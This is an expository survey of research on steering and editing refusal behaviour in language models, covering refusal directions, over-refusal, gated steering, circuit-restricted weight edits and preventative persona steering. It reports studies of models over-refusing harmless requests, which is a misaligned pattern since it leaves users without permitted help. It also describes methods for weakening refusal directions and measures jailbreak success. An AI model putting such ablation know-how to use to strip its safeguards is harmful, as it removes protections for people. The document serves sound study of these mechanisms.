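The 11 directions come from different kinds of request. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) show that many directions can control refusal even for one kind, harmful requests. They used gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages, to search for a vector. Adding more of the vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to affect refusal without changing the model's answers to harmless requests.

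They then extended the search to several vectors at once. Given N vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another, a refusal cone is the set of all combinations

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

and every direction in the cone has to satisfy both properties. The coefficients cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal direction works against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with more than one dimension, which contain infinitely many directions that work.

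Directions at right angles may not be separate mechanisms, because later layers are nonlinear and an edit along one direction can change how the model responds to another. The paper therefore defines a stricter condition, representational independence, under which intervening on one direction leaves the other unaffected. Several refusal directions also met this condition, and the researchers conclude that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

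That conclusion may be too strong, because a vector found by such a search may play little part in the model's ordinary refusals. The cones still show that many different vectors can work as refusal vectors. Vectors computed for other purposes, including some for character traits, can also change refusal.

The optimised directions were nonetheless better than the difference of means. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the two on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs safe requests with similar unsafe ones. At any given level of over-refusal, models steered with the optimised direction refused more of the unsafe requests. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, removing the difference-of-means direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it to 51.4. Some of the side effects of a refusal edit therefore come from how researchers computed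 the direction, and a better objective reduced them without requiring knowledge of which components were involved.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may combine information about whether the request is harmful with information about whether the model is about to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B by comparing two token positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

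At each position, they computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then took the cases in which the model made a mistake and measured which average each activation h resembled more:

score = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

At the end of the request, harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the harmless average. By the end of the prompt, they were closer to the refused average, although in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. Harmful requests that the model answered showed the opposite pattern. The end of the request therefore seems to reflect mainly harmfulness, and the end of the prompt mainly refusal.

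This suggests that when the models over-refuse, they usually represent the request as harmless and refuse it anyway. Teaching a model to recognise harm better may therefore do little for such cases, while editing the refusal signal would address the fault more directly.

Zhao and colleagues also computed a difference-of-means direction at each position, giving one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

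This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction influences how a model assesses a request. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The direction might make "No" more likely whatever the question is, in which case the answer would be little evidence of whether the model's assessment had stayed the same. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) provides another kind of evidence. It found separate sets of SAE features for harm and for refusal, with the harm features acting on the refusal features.

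The separation could also help make a repair more specific. Zhao and colleagues used their score at the end of the request, averaged over layers, to detect harmful requests. On harmless XSTest requests that the models had refused, this detector was correct in 100% of cases for Llama 2, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen 2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe requests, was correct in 84.4%, 50% and 50% of the same cases. A developer could apply a false-refusal edit only when the detector classifies a request as harmless, much as Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that a probe had flagged.

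Such a detector would also miss some harmful requests. It recognised 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen 2. These are difficult cases, since the models themselves had failed to refuse them. Before relying on the detector, a developer would need to know how often it mistakes a correctly refused request for a harmless one.

### When fewer refusals do not mean better answers

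Most of these studies count refusals. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) also examined what models say when they do respond. They gave eight models social-media posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The quality of the response matters a great deal here, because someone who writes such a post usually needs support, and a refusal leaves them without it.

In six open models, a refusal direction computed from general harmful and harmless instructions predicted which disclosures a model would refuse, even though none of the instructions concerned suicide or self-harm. Weakening the direction in Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models that refused most often, reduced the refusals. If a repair only has to lower the refusal rate, the diagnosis was correct and the edit worked.

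Removing refusals did not make responses reliably safer, and in several cases it made them riskier. The researchers measured risk with a list of 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information or agreeing uncritically with harmful beliefs. Without any edit, 18–64% of responses to posts from a Reddit support forum had at least one of these faults, although most of the models rarely refused. The main problem was inattention to what the person had disclosed, which removing refusals does not fix.

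A response protocol developed with clinicians consistently reduced both refusals and risk when added to the prompt. A language model did the scoring, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. But the comparison shows that changing the prompt can work better than editing a correctly identified direction when refusals are only part of the problem.

### Which components write the refusal direction

The work described so far makes the diagnosis more detailed but does not identify which parts of the model produce the refusal signal. In four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) traced the general refusal direction to the attention and MLP components that write it.

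Because the residual stream is a sum, the refusal direction r at a given layer is the total of what all earlier components contributed. If r_c is the difference between a component's average output on harmful requests and its average output on harmless ones, its share of the direction is

α_c = (r_c · r) / |r|²

A component with α_c = 0.1 supplies a tenth of the direction, and one with a negative value writes against it.

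Attention made the largest individual contributions in all four models, which fits its role of carrying information between token positions. MLP contributions were smaller and spread over more layers, and in Qwen3 4B two MLPs contributed against refusal.

A subset of 28–48% of the earlier components was enough to reproduce most of the effect of editing the whole residual stream. The subset accounted for only 50–63% of the direction itself, and many small contributions made up the rest. In two of the models, the excluded components could also affect refusal somewhat, so there is some redundancy. The result identifies the components that write the direction, but it is not a full circuit because it doesn't trace the connections between them or find what reads the direction later.

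Editing only the selected components reduced side effects in one of the four models, Phi-4-mini. There, an edit to all the earlier components lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 22.4 points and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 28.1. The restricted edit lowered each score by less than 2 points. In the other three models, the full edit lowered either score by at most 1.6 points, so there was little damage to prevent. In two of them, the restricted edit was slightly worse than the full one on GSM8K.

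The restricted edit also left out about half of the residual stream's coordinates, so the comparison does not show whether the improvement in Phi-4-mini came from choosing components or from choosing coordinates. If choosing coordinates was what helped, tracing the components was unnecessary, because selecting coordinates requires only the direction.

Siu and colleagues selected components by their effect on harmful requests, which is the more important limitation for over-refusal. If the same components write the signal for correct and false refusals, restricting an edit to them cannot separate the two, although it might still spare other abilities. If partly different components write the false-refusal signal, a developer could edit only those. The circuit analysis by Maskey and colleagues gives some support to the second possibility, since it points to late attention heads that differ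 between tasks.

Researchers could directly test whether targeting specific components helps repair over-refusal. They would apply the false-refusal vector of Wang and colleagues in two ways, once to the whole residual stream and once only to the components that write the vector. After tuning both versions equally, they would compare them on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, on harmful requests, and on capability. Circuit-restricted edits that add refusals to a model address a different fault, so they cannot answer this question.

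Such a test could include light retraining as a third version. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a single layer and reduced over-refusal on several benchmarks, while the model continued to handle harmful requests properly. An edit based on components would have to outperform both this retraining and a vector to justify the extra work of finding the components.

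## Circuit-guided edits tested against steering vectors

The most direct comparison between a circuit-guided edit and steering concerns the opposite fault, a model that refuses too little. For example, a company may not want its assistant to give legal opinions, but the underlying model gives them readily. The repair must add refusals only in that category. Adding the general refusal direction also makes a model refuse harmless requests, so a fair comparison needs a form of steering that acts only on some prompts.

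### Gated steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed such a method. It uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v produces refusals, and the condition vector c indicates whether a prompt belongs to the chosen category:

x → x + αv if |cos(x, c)| > θ; otherwise x stays the same

Suppose the second coordinate of an activation measures how much a prompt is about crime, so that c = (0,1), and the threshold θ is 0.5. An activation of (1,3) has a cosine of 0.95 with c, so the gate opens and the model refuses. An activation of (3,1) has a cosine of 0.32, and the model answers as usual. (The real method also passes the activation's projection onto c through a squashing function.)

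Lee and colleagues derived both vectors from contrasting examples. For the behaviour vector, they paired 100 everyday instructions with the openings of 100 refusals and 100 compliant replies. For a condition vector for harm, they used 4,050 harmful prompts and 4,050 harmless ones. For each vector, they took the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. This is close to the difference of means when the difference between the two sets accounts for most of the variation. They then searched over layers and thresholds to set the gate.

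The refusal vector alone made a small Qwen model decline to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, the model answered, though it listed the European Union as a country.

Gated steering needs no circuit, because the condition vector only has to predict the category and the behaviour vector only has to change the response. Its weak point is the gate, since a harmless prompt that opens it gets the full refusal vector. *GAPS* (2026) replaces this single all-or-nothing gate with one for each coordinate of the activation. It steers a coordinate only if that coordinate distinguishes the wanted concept from the unwanted one and its current value is more typical of the unwanted one.

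### Confining a weight edit to selected channels

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) change the model's weights instead, so the edited model runs without any extra steps. They use Lee and colleagues' prompts, which cover crime, hate speech, health, legal opinions and sexual content. Each category has 700 training prompts and 500 test prompts, and there is a harmless set of the same size. "Harmful" here means only that the policy calls for a refusal. One health prompt, for example, asks for three words on feeling unwell.

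The edit selects among the output channels of the MLPs. Each channel corresponds to one slice of the weight matrix through which an MLP writes to the residual stream, and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of them per layer. The method, C-ΔΘ, has five steps:

1. Run the model twice on each harmful prompt, once followed by an opening that refuses ("I have to decline") and once by an opening that complies.
2. Estimate how much each channel contributes to the difference between the two runs.
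3. Keep the 15% or 20% of channels with the largest estimates across the whole model. These form the mask, which covers less than 5% of the model's parameters.
4. Fine-tune two copies of the model on the harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, setting the gradient to zero for all weights outside the mask.
5. Subtract the weights of the complying copy θ⁻ from those of the refusing copy θ⁺, and add a multiple of the difference to the original weights: θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻).

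Ordinary attribution patching would fail at step 2. Kasliwal and colleagues measure a channel's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities and those of the refusing run. The divergence is zero in the refusing run and can never be negative, so its gradient there is zero as well. Every channel would therefore get an estimate of zero. Attribution patching with integrated gradients avoids this because it uses the average gradient over m points:

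estimated change = (a′ − a) · (g₁ + … + g_m)/m

Suppose a channel's value, a, is 0 in the refusing run and 2 in the complying run, and the divergence equals a². The gradient is 2a, which is zero at the start, so the ordinary estimate of the change is zero. At a = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the gradients are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 4, the true change. The researchers also used three steps.

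Step 5 applies the idea behind a difference of means to weights, so whatever both copies learn, such as starting with a stock phrase, largely cancels out. This cancellation probably matters a great deal, since neither copy sees any harmless prompts in training. When the researchers only trained models to refuse, with no complying copy to subtract and no mask, the models refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model and category.

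The mask is not a full circuit, because it lists channels without tracing the connections between them and leaves out attention heads, even though Siu and colleagues found that attention made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. The two runs in step 1 use the same prompt and differ only in how the reply begins, so the estimates favour channels that respond to a refusing or complying opening. These may not be the channels that detect a request for help with crime.

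The masks for different categories overlap heavily. On Llama 3.1 8B, the masks for two categories share about 73% of their channels on average, compared with 20% for random masks of the same size. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that one sparse network supports refusal in all five categories. The masks might also overlap because every category uses the same stock openings.

The selected channels are mostly in layers 1–6 and the last layer, while the steering vectors in the comparison act on layers 17–24, so the mask can't be used to choose where to add a vector.

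### The crime category on Llama 3.1 8B

The clearest results in favour of the mask are for crime on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 42.2% | 1.2% |
| Plain steering | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| Gated steering | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Weight edit without the mask | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Weight edit with the mask | 83.6% | 2.6% |

All four methods roughly double the rate at which the model refuses harmful prompts. Plain steering also makes it refuse a quarter of harmless prompts. The masked and unmasked edits change the same family of MLP weights, but adding the mask lowers refusal of harmless prompts by 12.8 points and refusal of harmful prompts by 2.4 points.

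Gated steering does about as well as the masked edit, refusing nine fewer of the 500 harmful prompts and four fewer of the 500 harmless ones. The large improvement over plain steering therefore comes from making the intervention selective, which a second vector can do without any information about components.

Gated steering is less consistent across models. On Llama 3.2 1B, it gave the same results on crime prompts as plain steering (65.4% harmful refusal and 48.6% over-refusal), so the gate seems to have opened on every prompt. The masked edit achieved 84.6% harmful refusal with 6.6% over-refusal. On Llama 3.2 3B, the gate opened too rarely on sexual content, and the model refused only 9.8% of those prompts.

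In other cases, gated steering refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than the masked edit. For legal opinions on Gemma 3 12B, it refused 47.4% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones, compared with 36.2% and 11.8% for the masked edit. For health on Llama 3.2 3B, it refused 28.8% and 0.2%, compared with 24.2% and 8.4% for the masked edit. These results contradict Kasliwal and colleagues' general claim that their method beats all the baselines at matched harmful refusal. A developer who can test the gate on the target model has no clear reason to prefer the masked edit on accuracy alone, though the edit is simpler to deploy.

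### Whether the mask causes the gain

Earlier work on stored facts has raised doubts about whether locating a mechanism helps to edit it. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute their gain to the mask, citing two controls. One is the edit without a mask, and the other uses an inverse mask of the least important channels, with the same training and strength. Each cell below gives harmful refusal, then over-refusal, in percent; the averages are calculated from their results.

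| Category | Llama 3.1 8B: no mask | Llama: mask | Llama: inverse mask | Gemma 3 4B: no mask | Gemma: mask | Gemma: inverse mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 65.0 / 1.2 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 90.8 / 2.8 | 79.8 / 2.8 |
| Hate | 79.6 / 0.8 | 83.6 / 1.0 | 74.6 / 1.0 | 85.0 / 1.0 | 91.0 / 1.2 | 87.0 / 0.6 |
| Health | 49.2 / 13.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 | 52.4 / 12.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 | 62.6 / 26.4 |
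| Legal | 46.8 / 7.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 34.0 / 6.4 | 36.8 / 11.2 | 27.2 / 8.2 |
| Sexual | 63.6 / 3.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 | 46.2 / 1.8 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 74.2 / 3.2 | 70.6 / 3.2 |
| Average | 65.0 / 8.3 | 65.0 / 5.6 | 44.7 / 1.3 | 65.9 / 5.2 | 69.0 / 5.6 | 65.4 / 8.2 |

On Llama, the inverse mask leads to about 20 points less refusal of harmful prompts on average than the masked edit, so the choice of channels clearly affects how far a given amount of training and scaling changes the model. On Gemma, the difference is only about 4 points. Unedited Gemma refuses 22.6% of the harmful prompts on average, so editing the supposedly least important channels produces over 90% of the masked edit's gain.

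Even the Llama result doesn't show that the selected channels are more selective, because the two edits had the same strength but different rates of harmful refusal. The inverse mask also produced less over-refusal on Llama, and a stronger inverse edit might have raised both harmful refusal and over-refusal. Only a comparison at equal harmful refusal could show which mask gives the better trade-off.

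The unmasked edit comes closer to such a comparison. Averaged over the five categories on Llama, it has the same harmful refusal as the masked edit and 2.7 points more over-refusal. Almost all of this difference comes from the crime category. In the other four, over-refusal averages 6.5% without the mask and 6.3% with it.

The unmasked edit is sometimes better. On Llama 3.2 3B, it gives higher harmful refusal and lower over-refusal than the masked edit for hate speech (74.0% and 0.8%, against 71.8% and 3.6%) and for health (32.8% and 3.2%, against 24.2% and 8.4%). For sexual content on Llama 3.1 8B, the mask adds one refusal of a harmful prompt in 500, but also 17 refusals of harmless prompts. On Gemma 3 12B, however, the mask clearly helps. It raises harmful refusal for sexual content from 65.8% to 84.0% and halves over-refusal to 1.2%.

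The edits in these comparisons also differ in more than the mask. The unmasked edit used a different kind of fine-tuning that learns a compact update to each weight matrix, and it ran for 25 passes through the data instead of 8. Kasliwal and colleagues chose the masked edit's strength to maximise harmful refusal under a cap on over-refusal, but tuned the unmasked edit only to match the resulting harmful refusal. The masked edit therefore had the advantage of tuning on both measures. A cleaner test would train the same number of randomly chosen channels in the same way and tune every version under the same cap.

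Another of their baselines, which fine-tunes every linear layer without a mask, shows the importance of tuning. For sexual content, Gemma 3 4B with this edit at a strength of 1.0 refused 83.0% of harmful prompts and 3.6% of harmless ones, slightly better overall than with the masked edit. At a strength of 1.5, refusal of harmless prompts jumped to 32.2%. Such jumps make this edit harder to tune than one restricted to MLP outputs. The researchers used 1.5 in their main comparison because it was the lowest strength that brought refusal of harmful prompts close to their own method's in every category.

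All the results come from a single random seed. For the crime edit on Llama 3.2 3B, the paper reports 67.0% harmful refusal with 10.8% over-refusal in the main results, but 81.2% with 1.4% in the experiments on combining categories. Changing the edit's strength would normally move both rates in the same direction, so something else probably differed too. The gap between the two sets of figures is as large as most of the effects credited to the mask.

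### Effects outside the chosen category

The low over-refusal figures come from ordinary instructions that have little in common with harmful requests. They don't show how the edited models treat harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about killing a Python process, or requests in other sensitive categories.

Kasliwal and colleagues test other categories with SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safety policy might forbid. On Llama 3.1 8B, the crime edit raised refusal from 65% to 100% on the legal prompts and from 67.5% to 97.5% on the sexual prompts. On Gemma 3 4B, it raised refusal of the legal prompts from 30% to 95%, while the edit for legal opinions raised it to 75%. Refusals also rose on the health set, though it has only ten prompts.

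The researchers present this as useful transfer and as further evidence for a shared network. For a developer who wanted the model to refuse help with crime but still answer legal questions, the edit would be too broad, because it seems to make the model refuse sensitive requests in general. Steering along any of Joad and colleagues' 11 refusal directions had much the same effect.

A developer can combine two edits into one model by averaging them, which halves any change that falls within only one edit's mask. On Gemma 3 4B, combining the sexual and health edits reduced over-refusal from about 6% to 1.6%, but refusal of harmful requests also fell, from 88.2% to 82.2% for sexual content and from 53.0% to 39.6% for health. Kasliwal and colleagues say that combining edits makes them more selective, but a simpler explanation is that averaging weakens each one.

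Side effects on general capability were small. On the two models tested most fully, MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original and GSM8K scores within 2.5. Llama's score for following precise instructions about format fell further in some categories, for example from 73.9 to 65.4 after the sexual-content edit. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) improved. On one benchmark, the crime edit raised Llama's refusal rate from 32.0% to 83.8%. But these tests compare only the original and masked models, so they don't show whether the mask made the edit less damaging or more robust than steering or an unmasked edit.

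### Steering along linked features

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, keep steering as the method of repair and use circuit information to build the vectors:

1. Decompose the activations into SAE features at four layers of Gemma 2 2B, or five of Llama 3.1 8B.
2. Link a feature in one of these layers to a feature in the next if both are active on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine above 0.10.
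3. Score each link by the share of target prompts on which it occurs minus the share of contrast prompts, and keep the 30 highest-scoring links.
4. At each layer, average the directions of the features that still have a link, and steer along this average with a negative strength λ.

For example, if a link occurs on 45% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, its score is 0.35. The cosine threshold is stricter than it looks, because the cosine between two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions is typically under 0.02 in absolute value.

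The links are still weak evidence of a mechanism. Two features can be active together and point in the same direction without one causing the other, and Saadatinia and colleagues describe their criteria as an approximation to causal influence. Because the residual stream carries vectors from layer to layer, many links may just connect a feature to a copy of itself in a later layer.

They tested the method on toxicity (with two data sets), anger, and sycophancy in multiple-choice questions. The table gives the fall in the average toxicity score or in the probability of the sycophantic answer. The figure in brackets is the perplexity of the steered text divided by that of the unsteered text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a ratio well above 1 suggests incoherent text and a ratio near 0 suggests repetition. A dash means no setting reduced the behaviour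 by at least 0.02 while keeping the ratio between 0.01 and 1.5.

| Method | Gemma: toxicity | Gemma: sycophancy | Llama: toxicity | Llama: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.053 (1.27) | — | 0.110 (0.80) | 0.202 (1.16) |
| Vector at one layer | 0.022 (1.02) | — | 0.090 (0.58) | — |
| Vectors at several layers | 0.070 (0.95) | — | 0.114 (0.83) | — |
| Probe directions at 20 attention heads | 0.119 (1.12) | — | — | 0.356 (1.03) |
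| CircuitSteer | 0.113 (1.32) | 0.057 (1.04) | 0.128 (0.51) | 0.156 (1.37) |

CircuitSteer's main advantage is that it was the only method with a valid result in all eight combinations of model and data set. It beat the ordinary vectors in all four columns here, although its lead over vectors at several layers in reducing Llama's toxicity is too small to be meaningful with 50 toxic test prompts. On the second toxicity data set, the vectors at several layers reduced Llama's toxicity more, by 0.060 against CircuitSteer's 0.034, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

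For sycophancy on Llama, a prompt instruction and steering along probe directions each worked better than CircuitSteer. On Gemma, only CircuitSteer worked, but it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer by less than six percentage points.

The ordinary vectors were at a disadvantage because the researchers placed them in the last few layers of each model, where little computation remains to influence. When they moved the vectors to CircuitSteer's layers in Gemma, the best reduction in toxicity rose to 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's. However, only two of the seven strengths they tried kept perplexity within the accepted range, compared with all seven for CircuitSteer. For sycophancy, the ordinary vectors pushed perplexity outside the range at every non-zero strength.

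This makes CircuitSteer easier to tune, but it doesn't show that linked features are necessary. The two methods produce vectors of different lengths, so the same λ can change the activations much more with one than with the other. The smallest non-zero strength tested was 1, and the ordinary vector might have worked for sycophancy at a lower strength.

The same problem affects a comparison on harmless prompts. At λ = −3, CircuitSteer raised median perplexity on Gemma from 27.5 to 30.4, while vectors at a single layer raised it to between 41.8 and 46.0. A fairer comparison, in which a language model judged toxicity and fluency across a range of strengths, also favoured CircuitSteer. The ordinary vectors reduced toxicity the most only when fluency dropped sharply.

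Strong CircuitSteer interventions reduce general capability, lowering MMLU scores by about three points and GSM8K scores by about two. There are no comparable scores for the ordinary steering vectors.

On a larger model, Qwen 3.5 27B, steering vectors at several layers reduced toxicity almost as much as CircuitSteer at λ = −3 (0.383 against 0.419) and slightly more at λ = −1 (0.241 against 0.212).

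Saadatinia and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method, keeping the strength fixed for each model. A dash here means perplexity fell outside the accepted range.

| Version | Gemma: toxicity | Gemma: sycophancy | Llama: toxicity | Llama: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| Links without the cosine condition | 0.088 | — | 0.073 | 0.093 |
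| Only links between opposed directions | 0.046 | — | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| Random directions in place of SAE features | 0.062 | — | — | — |
| One layer only | 0.057 | — | 0.090 | 0.193 |

They conclude that every part of the method is necessary, but the results support this only for sycophancy on Gemma. On Llama, steering at one layer reduced sycophancy more than the full method did, with a much better perplexity ratio (1.04 against 1.49), and reduced toxicity by the same amount. On Gemma, toxicity fell further without the cosine condition, and random directions achieved most of the full method's reduction. The Llama results support using SAE features, since random directions gave no valid result on that model.

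The links depend heavily on the choice of contrast prompts. For toxicity on Gemma, the researchers replaced the usual harmless prompts with unrelated web text. Only 7% of the links found in either version occurred in both, yet the two versions' steering vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.60. Toxicity still fell by 0.118, compared with 0.167 with the original prompts. Because different sets of links can lead to similar repairs, any one set is a poor diagnosis of what causes the toxicity.

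Using unrelated text as the contrast eliminated the effect on sycophancy, because that text lacked the multiple-choice format of the target prompts. Even new contrast prompts from the same source reduced the effect from 0.070 to 0.014. CircuitSteer therefore depends on well-matched examples at least as much as a difference-of-means direction does.

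## Character traits and steering during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on flawed data often gives it unwanted character traits. For example, training on medical answers that contain mistakes can make a model generally more likely to flatter users or invent facts. In 2025 a team in the Anthropic Fellows Program introduced persona vectors, which represent such traits as directions, and a way to use them during training to keep a model from acquiring these traits.

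### Computing a persona vector

A persona vector is a difference-of-means direction computed from a model's own responses. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation). One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it not to.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under every prompt, which gives 200 responses.
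3. Average the activations over all the tokens of each response, then take the difference of means between responses with the trait and responses without it.

Most studies also have a second language model judge whether each response followed the instruction, and discard those that did not. A judge later scores the steered model's responses from 0 to 100 for trait expression and coherence.

Using the same questions on both sides of the comparison controls for topic, but not for the other things an instruction changes. A model told to make things up will answer questions it would otherwise decline, so a hallucination vector may also point towards answering rather than declining. The procedure fails if the model refuses the instruction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not compute an "evil" vector this way for the open model gpt-oss-20b because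 the model would not write the examples.

### Subtracting the vector or training against it

One way to repair a fine-tuned model is to subtract an unwanted trait's vector whenever the model runs. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the model can fit the flawed data with less change to its weights towards that trait.

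Suppose one coordinate of an activation measures hallucination. It starts at 0, and fitting the flawed data requires a value of 3.

| Method | Added during training | Learned by the weights | Added at inference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Subtraction at inference | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Preventative steering | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger preventative steering | 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

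Subtraction and preventative steering both bring the coordinate back to 0, but only subtraction disturbs the activations of the finished model. Preventative steering has to happen during training, so it cannot repair a model that already has the trait.

The method's developers compared the two methods in a follow-up experiment on learning new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, each rephrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. They expected this training to make the model hallucinate more in general, because new true facts are much like inventions in that both go beyond what it learned before. They steered at every layer and found the strength at which each method brought hallucination back to its original level, a score of about 20.

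| Version | New facts answered correctly | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% | — |
| Fine-tuning alone | 93% | — |
| With subtraction at inference (strength 2.0) | 37% | substantially lower |
| With preventative steering (strength 1.25) | 79% | largely preserved |

Preventative steering lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, and subtraction lowered it by 56. Subtraction may do more harm because recalling a new fact and inventing one both require the model to state something its original training did not support.

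In a second experiment, the developers applied preventative steering during fine-tuning on two harmless data sets, one of correct medical answers and one of answers the model had written itself. Neither produced an unwanted trait without steering. With steering, the scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, and MMLU hardly changed. This drop matches the last row of the toy example. It may be welcome, but it shows that the method changes a model even when there is no fault to prevent.

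Stable MMLU scores are also weak evidence that nothing else changed. When Izawa and colleagues steered models along six trait vectors, MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5% for five of the vectors, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. MMLU scores do reflect some side effects, such as the damage from subtraction in the new-facts experiment.

### An independent test on harmful data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventative steering against emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets with subtly harmful answers, with and without an "evil" vector at strength 5. The table gives the share of misaligned answers without and with the vector, in that order.

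| Fine-tuning data | General questions | Questions like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

Broad misalignment fell by 96.6% on average, and the answers became more coherent. On three of the data sets, the model also learned the narrow behaviour less well (last column). Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because they want a defence that blocks the broad trait but still lets customers teach a model an unusual task.

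Performance on harmless tasks suffered little in ordinary fine-tuning. The model learned arithmetic with swapped operators about as well as before, and its accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 48.8%.

Adding the evil vector did, however, prevent improvement during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Without steering, this training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the vector added at strength 1, accuracy ended at 66.0%, and at strength 5 it dropped to 38.3%. These are averages over three runs, while most of the other scores come from one. Steering probably had this effect because the steered model has to produce good answers before training can reward them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning supplies the answers.

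The broad misalignment could also be prevented without a vector. Mixing in 5% carefully chosen harmless examples reduced it by 94.3% and preserved performance on the narrow tasks. Mixing in randomly chosen harmless examples also worked in reinforcement learning, where accuracy reached 91.3%.

### Side effects on refusal

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, point out that the evidence for preventative steering's safety was based on capability scores. They therefore measured how three models respond to harmful requests after fine-tuning on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination. During training, they added the vector for the trait being taught at one layer, at strengths from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3. They mainly measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, which is the share of its harmful requests for which a model produces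 the harmful content.

| Model | Attack success with hallucination data, strength 0 → 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed the model's responses to harmful requests far more than its hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96%. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. A developer who checked only capability and hallucination would have missed the change in responses to harmful requests.

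Tang and colleagues conclude that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. The size of the contrast is less certain than it appears in the table, because a score close to 100 leaves little room to register small changes in a strong trait. The hallucination data alone also seem to weaken refusal, so the vector may mainly prevent that damage. At strength 0, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B was 72% after training on the hallucination data but only 20% after training on the sycophancy data.

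Extending the toy example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Let the second coordinate measure compliance with harmful requests, and suppose the hallucination vector is (3,1), so it has a compliance component. The model starts at (0,0).

| What the training data require | Model after ordinary fine-tuning | Model after preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination only: (3,0) | (3,0) | (0,−1) |
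| Hallucination and compliance: (3,1) | (3,1) | (0,0) |

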